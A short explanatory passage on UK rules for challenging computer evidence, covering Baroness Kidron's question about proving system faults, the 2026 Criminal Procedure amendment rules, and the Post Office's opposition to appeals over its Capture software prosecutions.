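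New rules could make evidence easier to challenge without changing the presumption itself. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how a person could prove a fault without proper access to the system. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee made in June, did not change the parts of the rules on expert evidence or hearsay, where an answer to her question would naturally go.

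The Post Office is opposing appeals by people it prosecuted over Capture, the accounting software that some branches used before Horizon. The Post Office's chairman says there seems to be other evidence against them, and that it isn't clear how far the prosecutions relied on Capture. The compensation advisory board rejects this and calls the Post Office's conflict of interest "blatant", according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*.
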